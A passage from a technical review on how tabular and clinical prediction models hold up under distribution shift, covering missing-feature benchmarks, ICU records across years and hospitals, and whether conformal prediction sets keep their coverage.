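In all the tests so far, the new data have the same columns as the old. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, study what they call feature shift, in which the set of available features changes. A model can simply ignore a new column, so they concentrate on columns that disappear after training. They do this in four ways:

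- They remove one column at a time, to compare the effect of losing each.
- They remove several columns, starting with those most strongly correlated with the outcome.
- They remove several columns, starting with the most weakly correlated.
- They remove random combinations of columns, testing up to 10,000 for each number removed.

A trained model still needs a value in every column, so Cheng and colleagues fill a missing column with its average in the training data, or with its most common value if it contains categories. They tested 24 models on 12 datasets. Three are boosted trees and 18 are neural networks, including TabPFN. The other three are Llama 3, a large language model that reads each row as text, and two language models adapted to tables, TabLLM and UniPredict.

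The table shows the average relative loss of accuracy on the four datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Model | 20% of columns removed | 40% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 6.5% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| XGBoost | 7.6% | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| CatBoost | 3.5% | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| TabPFN | 4.8% | 11.8% | 23.5% |
| Plain MLP | 2.4% | 6.2% | 18.5% |
| NODE (neural network) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
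| ModernNCA (looks up similar rows) | 16.1% | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3 | 4.5% | 11.8% | 24.4% |
| TabLLM | 2.2% | 4.2% | 6.6% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that most models perform poorly when columns are missing and that language models adapted to tables show promise. They also find that performance falls roughly in line with the importance of the missing columns, and that models that do well with all columns tend to do well when some are missing.

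A small relative loss doesn't necessarily mean a model is good, because a model that was barely better than a constant prediction has little accuracy to lose. In the most extreme test, every column is missing and every gap is filled with an average, so all cases look identical and a model gives them all the same answer. Its accuracy depends only on which answer that is. LightGBM loses 35.3% of its accuracy in this test and NODE loses 17.9%, but neither is using any information about the case.

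Three of the 12 datasets ("electricity", "eye_movements" and "bike") appear to come from the same sources as datasets that TabReD lists as having leaks, though their row counts differ. If a leak comes from one column, removing that column would cause a large drop in performance that would not occur in real use.

### A laboratory test that a hospital stops ordering

A hospital can lose a feature in this way, for example when it stops ordering a blood test that a risk model uses. If the software fills in the average result, the harm can be much greater than the loss of accuracy suggests.

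In a constructed example, 1,000 patients have a test. The result is 4 for 200 of them and 0 for the other 800. A perfectly calibrated model calculates the log-odds of disease as the test result minus 4. This gives a predicted risk of 50% for the first group, where 100 patients have the disease, and 1.8% for the second, where about 14 do. The hospital treats anyone with a predicted risk above 10%.

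Once the test is gone, the software enters the average result, 0.8, for everybody, so the log-odds become −3.2 and every patient gets a predicted risk of 3.9%.

| | With the test | With the average filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted risk | 11.4% | 3.9% |
| Patients who have the disease | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Patients treated | 200 | 0 |
| Accuracy (50% threshold) | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.50 |
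| Net benefit (10% threshold) | 0.089 | 0 |

Accuracy doesn't change, but the hospital now treats nobody. Risk rises steeply at high test values, so a model given the average test result underestimates the group's average risk.

Unlike most shifts, this one is easy to notice, and the hospital can retrain the model on its old records without the missing column. In the example, the retrained model would give everyone a risk of 11.4%. That is calibrated, but retraining can't recover the information that the test provided, so the hospital would treat all 1,000 patients, for a net benefit of only 0.016.

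A real hospital may also keep ordering the test only for patients who look seriously ill. The missing values then belong mostly to healthier patients, and filling them in with the average would overestimate the risk for many of these patients. TabFSBench doesn't cover this situation because it removes a column for every case.

The last two columns of the table below show which of a user's needs each suite scores.

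| Suite | Type of shift | Type of task | Main metrics | Calibration or coverage | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts, weather | Climate and season | Regression and nine classes | RMSE, accuracy, R-AUC, F1 | No, only the order of uncertainties | Only handing cases to a perfect expert |
| Shifts 2.0, ship | Wind speed and time | Regression | RMSE, R-AUC, F1 | No, only the order of uncertainties | Only handing cases to a perfect expert |
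| TabReD | Gradual change over time | Regression and yes-or-no | RMSE, AUROC | No | No |
| TabFSBench | Missing columns | Regression, yes-or-no and several classes | RMSE, accuracy, AUROC | No | No |

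## Hospital records across years and sites

TableShift's medical tasks don't test models on later years or in other hospitals, but other researchers have done both, mostly with intensive-care records.

### Later patients in the same hospital

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from one Boston hospital, and grouped its adult intensive-care patients into four periods: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Each period has 9,000 to 10,000 patients, with one ICU stay per patient. Four hours after admission, a neural network predicted four outcomes from the patient's recorded diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions, test results and bedside measurements.

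| Outcome | Prevalence, 2008–2010 → 2017–2019 | Loss of AUROC in 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis within 7 days | 12.7% → 10.6% | 0.090 |
| Stay of more than 3 further days | 29.8% → 35.2% | Smaller than for sepsis |
| Invasive ventilation within 24 hours | 10.2% → 11.4% | Smaller than for long stays |
| Death in hospital within 7 days | 7.4% → 7.2% | Smaller than for long stays |

The loss is the difference in AUROC, on patients from 2017–2019, between a network trained on data from 2008–2010 and one trained on data from 2017–2019. Both networks are tested on the same patients, so the loss, unlike a shift gap, can't come from later patients being harder to predict. Prevalence changed most for sepsis and long stays, the two outcomes with the largest losses. But strict label shift, in which only prevalence changes, would have left AUROC unchanged, so something else must have changed too.

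Guo and colleagues also plotted a calibration error, the average distance between the predicted risks and a fitted calibration curve, but the only numbers they discuss are AUROCs. For sepsis, they worked out what happens to 100 patients, 11 of whom develop it, if doctors act on a predicted risk above 10%. The net benefits below are calculated from their published sensitivities and specificities.

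| Training data | Test data | Sensitivity | Specificity | False positives | False negatives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 25 | 4 | 0.044 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 32 | 5 | 0.027 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 29 | 3 | 0.052 |
| 2008–2016, with an adaptation method | 2017–2019 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 28 | 3 | 0.051 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 23 | 4 | 0.041 |

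The old model lost over a third of its net benefit, but it was still more useful than acting on everyone, which has a net benefit of 0.011. Ordinary training on 2008–2016 data more than made up for the loss. At this threshold, the 2008–2016 model did better than the one trained on 2017–2019 data, although Guo and colleagues report that the newest model ranked sepsis patients better. The 2008–2016 model likely did better partly because it learned from about 12,000 patients, compared with about 5,000 for the newest model.

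The special methods added almost nothing. Guo and colleagues treated each period as a separate training population and tried five methods on 2008–2016:

- Group DRO, with the periods as its groups.
- Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for an internal representation of patients for which the same final classifier is best in every period.
- Three methods that make the representations of different periods resemble each other.

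They also used the last three for unsupervised domain adaptation, which adds patients from the new population without their outcomes. Adding up to 1,500 such patients from 2017–2019 made no meaningful difference.

The methods' AUROC differed from that of ordinary training by −0.003 to 0.050. Guo and colleagues conclude that the methods failed to help, so a positive difference presumably means a lower AUROC than ordinary training. Tuning mostly led to settings so weak that the methods hardly differed from ordinary training, and stronger settings gave no improvement.

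### What changes in a hospital

The mix of patients is one thing that changes over the years. In Guo and colleagues' data, the share of white patients fell from 75% to 61% in a decade, while the average age stayed at 63 or 64.

Coding rules also changed in 2015, when US hospitals replaced version 9 of the International Classification of Diseases with version 10. The two versions don't match one to one. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, converted old codes to new ones for a New York hospital. They used the most frequent replacement when an old code had several, and dropped codes that had none in the official conversion table. A model that counts diagnosis codes can therefore receive different inputs for the same illness.

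Staff also change what they measure. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Boston hospital suddenly began to record one blood pressure measurement more often in 2004. If doctors used to order a test only for the sickest patients and later order it for everyone, having had the test no longer suggests that a patient is in danger.

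Treatment policy can cause concept shift. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Their effect on blood pressure should be the same everywhere, but their association with death depends on how ill a patient must be before doctors prescribe them. If a hospital starts prescribing them earlier in a patient's illness, more of its patients on vasopressors will survive.

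### When the record software changes

In 2008, the Boston hospital replaced its record software, CareVue, with a system called MetaVision, which gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. For a model that treats each code as a column, the change has these effects:

1. In the old data, column 211 contains heart rates and column 220045 is empty. Training produces a model that relies on the first column and ignores the second.
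2. After the switch, column 211 is empty for every patient, so a program fills in a substitute value.
3. Column 220045 now contains the heart rates, but the model has no rule for using them.
4. The same thing happens to the other vital signs and laboratory tests. Only the columns for sex and race keep their meaning.

Gaps in the records can also mislead the model. Nestor and colleagues' models received a marker for whether each item had been measured. Before 2008, a missing test might mean that a doctor saw no need for it, but afterwards it might mean only that the test had a new code.

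Nestor and colleagues measured the drop in performance on 21,877 ICU stays from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. They used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict death in the ICU, which occurred in 7.4% of stays. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they retrained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year's patients.

They then used clinical knowledge to group the 181 codes into 68 concepts and repeated the test. For example, both heart rate codes became one column, and four codes for the white blood cell count became another.

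| Model | Average AUROC, original codes | Average AUROC, grouped codes | Largest drop, original codes | Largest drop, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Each drop compares 2003 with the worst later year, so part of it is chance. Still, the pattern is clear. Yearly retraining didn't prevent the drops; just after the switch, almost all the training data still had the old codes. Most models using the original codes did not recover quickly, and GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of new data.

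A random split would have hidden most of this, because patients from before and after the switch would be in both the training and test data. With the original codes, the random forest has an AUROC of 0.82 on random splits but averages 0.76 when tested year by year. With grouped codes, it has an AUROC of 0.86 on random splits and averages 0.85 year by year.

A new code for a single blood test is easier to miss than a full change of software, and the grouping works only if someone keeps it up to date. Nestor and colleagues' groups are specific to this database, so another hospital would need its own. Automatic grouping by measurement name helped two of the four models somewhat, but not the random forest or the LSTM.

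Guo and colleagues used only patients recorded in MetaVision, so their loss of 0.090 for sepsis doesn't include the software change.

Calibration can also worsen while ranking stays about the same. Nestor and colleagues cite Davis and colleagues (2017), who studied models that predict kidney injury in hospital. Over nine years, the models largely kept their performance, but several types became less well calibrated.

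### From some US regions to another

Differences between places do not necessarily make a model worse at ranking patients by risk. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) predicted hospital deaths for 30,680 patients in eICU, which covers over 200 US hospitals. They trained on data from the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on data from the South, whose patients looked the most distinct.

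A model trained in the ordinary way had an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a model trained on southern patients and 0.878 for one trained on all regions. The seven domain generalization methods therefore had no loss to recover, and they scored between 0.856 and 0.876. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the South probably isn't out-of-distribution.

That conclusion applies to ranking. Calibration could still differ between regions, because death rates ranged from 9.4% in the Midwest to 14.4% in the West. A region also averages over many hospitals, and a single hospital can be much more unusual than its region.

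Zhang and colleagues then created harsher shifts. In one, they added a false column that matched the outcome for about 90% of training patients but only 10% of southern patients. Ordinary training produced an AUROC of 0.305, worse than guessing. The best of the other methods reached 0.400, compared with 0.879 without the false column.

Choosing the settings on a separate group of patients, for whom the false column was pure noise, made a much larger difference. It raised the score for ordinary training to 0.678 and for IRM, the best method in that comparison, to 0.733. Even in this extreme case, suitable validation data helped more than a special training method.

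Other splits of eICU do produce a gap. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) trains on the Northeast and South, tests on the West or Midwest, and reports a substantial difference between models with and without access to the target region. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) tests on the 20 most unusual of 206 hospitals, where the average ICU stay is 155 hours instead of 128. Those 20 hospitals contribute only 626 stays, and the paper cautions that the result isn't an estimate for a typical eICU hospital. As with TableShift, the size of the gap depends on how researchers chose the split.

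### Nine databases on three continents

Londschien and colleagues ran a much broader test on nine ICU databases covering about 400,000 patients. They predicted kidney injury within 48 hours, circulatory failure within 8 hours, and future blood levels of creatinine and lactate.

| Database | Source | Years | ICU stays | Prevalence of kidney injury | Prevalence of circulatory failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
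| eICU | 207 US hospitals | 2015–2016 | 188,257 | 10.2% | 17.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | One hospital, Boston | 2008–2022 | 93,679 | 8.1% | 13.2% |
| MIMIC-III, CareVue part | The same Boston hospital | 2001–2008 | 34,154 | 5.0% | 13.4% |
| HiRID | One hospital, Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,586 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 2020–2022 | 28,150 | 4.3% | 15.1% |
| SICdb | One hospital, Austria | 2013–2021 | 27,115 | 4.1% | 3.9% |
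| AUMCdb | One hospital, Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 22,897 | 3.9% | 9.3% |
| PICdb | One children's hospital, China | 2010–2018 | 13,516 | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Zigong | One hospital, China | 2019–2020 | 2,583 | 3.6% | 4.6% |

Some of the variation in prevalence comes from record-keeping. The two Chinese databases rarely include the blood pressure measurement that defines circulatory failure, so Londschien and colleagues used a different rule there for patients without it. As a result, both the patients and the definition of the label differ between databases.

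Their method, anchor regression, penalizes a model for being wrong on average in any one database:

minimize: sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × sum over databases of n × (mean error)²,

where n is the number of cases in the database. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. Take two databases of 100 cases each. Model A has a mean squared error of 1.00 in both, but its predictions are on average 0.3 too low in one and 0.3 too high in the other. Model B has a mean squared error of 1.05 and no average error in either. At γ = 1, the totals are 200 for A and 210 for B, so A is preferred. At γ = 2, the penalty adds 18 to A's total and nothing to B's, so B is preferred. V-REx, in contrast, penalizes unequal losses.

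Londschien and colleagues also built a version for boosted trees. For each of six databases, they trained on the other five. They set aside the Chicago database and the two Chinese ones, which they considered especially different, and tested on them after training on all six.

For creatinine, the penalty reduced the boosted trees' squared error by about 1% on four databases and about 3% on data from the children's hospital. For kidney injury, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve by up to about 4%. This area is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Londschien and colleagues call this a rare success for domain generalization in intensive care.

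However, these gains assume a well-chosen γ, and a hospital would have to choose γ without seeing its own results. Choosing γ by performance across the training databases usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals. The scores for kidney injury and circulatory failure also don't measure calibration.

A more useful result for a hospital may be how much other hospitals' data are worth. Londschien and colleagues calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from scratch. For five of the six main databases, the answer was about 1,500 to 15,000. This suggests three strategies:

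- With very few local patients, use the external model unchanged.
- With more, keep the questions in its decision trees but adjust their numbers to the local data.
- With somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000, train on local data alone, because the external data no longer help.

For creatinine and lactate at the children's hospital, the external data were only about as useful as data from 100 local patients. Even a small local sample can therefore be better than many records from a very different population.

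### Pretrained models of patient records

A pretrained model of patient records reads each patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. It first learns general patterns from millions of events, often by predicting the next one. A hospital can then use the model's internal summary of each patient as input to a simple model that predicts a particular outcome.

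Jeanselme and colleagues trained six such models, each with about 120 million parameters, on the records of 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's hospital in New York, and again on MIMIC-IV. They tested the models on up to 14 outcomes, including death, readmission and new diagnoses such as pancreatic cancer. For each outcome, they also included the best of four conventional models in the comparison. The table shows average ranks out of seven, where lower is better, for three of the pretrained models and the conventional one.

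| Model | AUROC, Columbia | Calibration, Columbia | AUROC, MIMIC-IV | Calibration, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | 1.79 | 4.71 | 1.33 | 4.67 |
| CEHR-GPT | 3.43 | 2.86 | 2.00 | 4.17 |
| LLaMA | 3.79 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| Best conventional model | 3.57 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 4.67 |

MOTOR, which is trained to predict when future events will happen, was the best at ranking patients but among the worst calibrated of the pretrained models. However, Jeanselme and colleagues note that the differences in calibration are small when each model has 100,000 labelled cases. With few labelled cases, the pretrained models had a clearer advantage in AUROC, but the best conventional model was more consistently well calibrated. A small hospital would benefit most from the pretrained models' better ranking but would have the least data for correcting the predicted risks.

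The pretrained models were also less helpful for rare outcomes. They had little or no advantage in predicting stroke or a type of leukaemia, each of which affected less than 1% of patients.

Jeanselme and colleagues tested transfer between hospitals by taking a model pretrained at Stanford and fitting only its final step, a logistic regression, on Columbia's data. It did consistently worse than the same kind of model pretrained at Columbia, and worse than the conventional models.

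They suggest that differences in patients and record-keeping are responsible. Columbia's patients have records on an average of 118.4 days a year, compared with 28.6 at Stanford, though the Stanford figure comes from a public sample of about 6,700 patients. The test covers one model and one pair of hospitals. A version of MOTOR was also available, but they couldn't test its transfer because they didn't know which units its training data used for laboratory results.

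Other evidence is more favourable to pretrained models. Londschien and colleagues describe a large pretrained ICU model by Burger and colleagues (2025) that performed as well in a new hospital as a model trained on several thousand local patients. Londschien and colleagues' own boosted trees did similarly well. Quadrupling the external data helped about as much as doubling the local data. Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, cite later studies by Guo and colleagues in which pretrained models held up better over time and adapted better to other hospitals. Adapting them still takes local data and computing resources, and Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, note that many health systems have little of either.

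### A few hospitals, seen again and again

The nine ICU databases come from five countries, and 78% of the stays are from the United States. No database comes from Africa, South America or South Asia. Seven of the nine cover a single hospital, and two of those seven cover the same hospital in Boston.

That hospital also supplied the data for Guo and colleagues, Nestor and colleagues, TableShift's ICU tasks and half of Jeanselme and colleagues' comparison. Agreement among these studies may therefore partly reflect how one teaching hospital treats patients and keeps records. Intensive care staff also measure everything unusually often, so the findings may not carry over to a general practice, where most of the columns would be empty.

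New work still depends on the same sources. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) uses 82 eICU hospitals and MIMIC-IV, where the shifts are between care units of the Boston hospital. Lu and Xu train on one racial group and test on the others, using US diabetes records from 1999 to 2008. They report an average gain of about 2 points in AUROC, but one of their four groups has only 641 records. None of these tests follows a model in use, where a warning, such as the sepsis alert made by the software company Epic, can change a patient's treatment and therefore the outcome.

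Privacy rules make it especially difficult to test models over time. MIMIC-III's curators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. This preserves the intervals within each patient's record but hides which patients came first. Nestor and colleagues needed a special agreement to get the true years, so most researchers using MIMIC-III have relied on random splits. eICU covers only two years, so it doesn't solve the problem.

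MIMIC-IV places each patient in a three-year period, which made Guo and colleagues' study possible. But as they acknowledge, periods this broad can't show how quickly a model gets worse. A sudden failure after a change in coding and a slow decline over three years could produce the same average, although a hospital would need to check its model much more often to catch the sudden failure.

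## Whether prediction sets keep their coverage

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, can size any model's prediction sets, but it guarantees the chosen coverage only if new cases resemble old ones. None of the benchmark suites described so far measures whether sets keep their coverage under shift, so the evidence comes from theory and separate studies.

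### How split conformal prediction works

Split conformal prediction is a fast version that leaves the trained model unchanged. For a model that predicts whether a patient will survive, it works like this:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model has not seen. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A high score means that the model found the outcome unlikely.
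3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, score every possible outcome in the same way, and return all those with a score no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration patients, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. Suppose this is 0.70. For a patient with a predicted 5% risk of death, "survives" scores 0.05 and "dies" scores 0.95, so the set contains only "survives". For a patient with a 40% risk, the scores are 0.40 and 0.60, so the set contains both outcomes. If the threshold were 0.30, this second patient's set would be empty. For a quantity such as blood pressure, the score is the size of the error, and the interval is the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

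The method guarantees that

0.9 ≤ probability that the set contains the true outcome ≤ 0.9 + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally probable. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among all 100 scores. It has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true outcome. Nothing in this argument requires the model to be good, though a bad model will usually need larger sets.

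The 90% coverage is an average over all patients and all possible calibration samples. When the threshold is set from 1,000 calibration cases, its coverage varies across such samples with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

### When the mix of patients changes

The guarantee is an average over patients, so coverage can differ between groups. Suppose nine tenths of patients belong to a group with 92% coverage and one tenth to a group with 72%. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, which is on target. At a clinic where the groups are equally large, overall coverage is 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 72% = 82%. This is a covariate shift, because only the mix of groups has changed.

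A hospital that knows the groups in advance can set a separate threshold for each. Both groups then have 90% coverage, and so does any mixture of them, as long as the distribution of scores within each group stays the same.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a more general remedy, which counts a calibration case more heavily if cases like it are more common in the new population. Let p(x) and q(x) describe how common the features x are in the calibration population and the new one. The density ratio is

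w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

and for a new case with features x, calibration case i gets the weight

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The threshold is now the lowest score at which the weights of calibration cases with that score or lower add up to at least 0.9. The new case's weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, is assigned to an infinitely high score, so if the calibration weights never reach 0.9, the set contains every outcome. If the density ratio is correct and the shift is strictly a covariate shift, coverage in the new population is at least 90%.

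In the two-group example, cases from the larger group get a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and those from the smaller group 0.5/0.1, or 5. This raises the threshold until average coverage at the new clinic is back to 90%. The groups can still differ, for example with 97% and 83%. The weighting also makes the threshold less precise because it relies heavily on a few cases. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

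(sum of the ratios)² / (sum of the squared ratios),

which here reduces 1,000 calibration cases to 360.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five features such as the angle of the wing. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. To create a covariate shift, they resampled the test data so that some values of two features became more common. They repeated this 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%.

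| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | Not shifted | 90.2% |
| Ordinary split conformal | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true density ratio | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, ratio estimated by logistic regression | Shifted | 91.0% |
| Weighted, ratio estimated by random forests | Shifted | 91.0% |

### What the weighting needs

The true density ratio is unknown in practice, so Tibshirani and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to tell new cases from calibration cases. If the classifier gives a case a probability c of being new, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c), up to a constant that cancels out. Training the classifier requires features from the new population but not outcomes.

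The ratio was fairly easy to estimate on the wing data, which had only five features and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. But the random forests sometimes gave a case a probability of 1 of being new, which would have made its ratio infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues had to limit the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, and some of the resulting intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression. With hundreds of hospital measurements as features, a classifier may separate two hospitals almost perfectly, leaving very few calibration cases with useful weight.

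The calibration data must also include every kind of case found in the new population, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally. A hospital that calibrates a readmission model only on planned admissions has no emergency admissions to weight more heavily.

Weighting by features can't correct a concept shift either. Suppose a model gives a large group of patients a 5% risk of death, and their sets contain only "survives". If the risk is right, coverage in this group is 95%. At another hospital, patients with the same features have a 15% risk, so coverage is 85%. If the features are equally common in both hospitals, every density ratio is 1 and the threshold stays where it was. (For strict label shift there is a counterpart that weights by outcome, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits to Podkopaev and Ramdas.)

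*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* predicted pancreatic cancer subtypes in a group of patients from another source. Coverage was 84.7% against a target of 95%, both with and without covariate-shift weights. A change in the relation between features and subtype could explain this, but so could poorly estimated weights.

### How much coverage can a shift cost?

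Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on the loss that holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift. Their method gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance instead of calculated from its features. Then

coverage lost ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the scores changes if the new case and calibration case i swap places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the populations the two cases come from. Ordinary split conformal prediction sets every weight to 1.

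The formula suggests giving low weights to cases that probably differ from the new one. A hospital worried about drift could give each patient slightly less weight than the patient who came after. However, low weights leave fewer cases to set the threshold. If every weight is zero, no coverage is lost, but only because the prediction set contains every possible outcome.

The limit is usually too loose to tell a hospital what coverage to expect. In the two-group example, the distance between the populations is 0.4, because the larger group's share falls from 90% to 50%. The version for independent cases allows coverage to fall by up to about 80 points, but the real loss is 8. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a simpler limit of one total variation distance, or 40 points here, but notes that this distance is impractical to estimate from data. *On a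 Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives generally tighter limits from the largest difference between the two populations in the share of scores below any one cut-off. This difference is more closely related to coverage, which is the share of scores below the threshold, but calculating it directly requires scores from the new population, which require labelled cases.

Barber and colleagues also point out that one can't know in advance whether a shift will lower or raise coverage. If outcomes become less variable, for example, the old intervals will be wider than necessary.

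### Coverage at other hospitals

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* measures coverage for models that predict death in hospital from data on the first day of intensive care. It uses 106,488 records from 82 eICU hospitals and splits the hospitals ten times into separate sets for training, calibration, testing and choosing how to group patients. The target coverage is 90%. The first three rows of the table use ordinary split conformal prediction, and the last row uses separate thresholds for "dies" and "survives".

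| Model | AUROC | Coverage | Coverage among patients who died | Average set size | Sets with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 1.22 | 22.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.884 | 89.5% | 15.5% | 0.95 | 0.0% |
| Neural network | 0.788 | 89.8% | 44.6% | 1.04 | 3.8% |
| XGBoost, separate thresholds | 0.884 | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.25 | 24.6% |

Overall coverage stayed almost exactly on target, but XGBoost's sets contained the true outcome for only 15.5% of the patients who died. Between 8.1% and 10.9% of patients in the test sets died, so giving every patient a set containing only "survives" would have achieved 89% to 92% coverage. When an outcome is rare, a constant prediction can therefore score well on coverage, just as it can on accuracy.

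This happens because of how the threshold is calculated. If a model gives the true outcome a probability above 50% for more than nine in ten patients, the threshold is below 0.5. A set can then include "dies" only if the predicted risk of death is above 50%, and few patients have a predicted risk that high. Logistic regression ranked patients about equally well but covered far more deaths, probably because its training gave deaths extra weight, which raises the predicted risks. In a related test, multiplying XGBoost's predicted odds of death by four raised coverage among deaths from 16.1% to 59.3%, while AUROC stayed the same and overall coverage hardly changed.

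Using separate thresholds for the two outcomes largely solves the problem, but a quarter of patients then get the set "survives or dies". That set may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but it doesn't help a doctor choose between treatments.

The overall figures also pool about 16 hospitals in each test, so low coverage in one can cancel out high coverage in another. In the paper's constructed example, a group of patients has 80% coverage at one hospital and 100% at another, which averages to exactly the 90% target. The paper's method sets separate thresholds for patients with and without a given measurement, such as urine output. With all test hospitals pooled, this brought coverage in the worse of the two groups 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points closer to the target, depending on the model and the database. Within individual eICU hospitals, the improvement was at most 0.45 points, and XGBoost's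 coverage moved slightly further from the target.

Coverage can also fall much further. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Their coverage was 97% on data like their training data, but 22% to 25% on MIMIC patients. Almost every set from two of the models held a single answer, so a doctor would have seen confident predictions that were wrong for about three in four patients.

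### Coverage before and after the summer of 2020

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tests whether coverage lasts over time, using eight tasks from a company's supply chain. Each task is to predict one detail of an order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained LightGBM models on orders from before February 2020 and calibrated them on half of the orders from February to July 2020. The table shows average coverage over 50 training runs on the other half and on orders after July. The target is 90%.

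| Detail to predict | Possible outcomes | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms of the order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Delivery terms of the item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
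| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |

In the worst cases, the prediction sets also became smaller, so the models appeared more certain as they became less reliable. For shipping conditions and sales group, the most important feature was the sales document number, which is a poor feature for predicting future orders because only about 2% of its values occurred in both the training and the later data. But coverage fell far less in the same test on orders from 2018 and 2019, so the pandemic probably contributed too.

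Lee also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as new outcomes arrive. It recovered 48 to 72 points of coverage on the three worst tasks but made the prediction sets much larger. On the sales group task, the sets grew to between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible outcomes, or roughly 340 to 410 outcomes per order.

### Does an accurate model keep its coverage?

The eICU results give no sign that more accurate models are better at keeping their coverage. The neural network ranked patients much less accurately than XGBoost, yet its overall coverage was just as close to 90%. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), which predicts sepsis deaths from gene activity, also reports that strong predictive performance did not guarantee coverage in four held-out groups of patients. Lee's study doesn't test this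 relationship because it compares coverage with later coverage, not with accuracy. Coverage before a shift is also a poor measure of a model's quality, since calibration is designed to bring it to about 90% for good and bad models alike.

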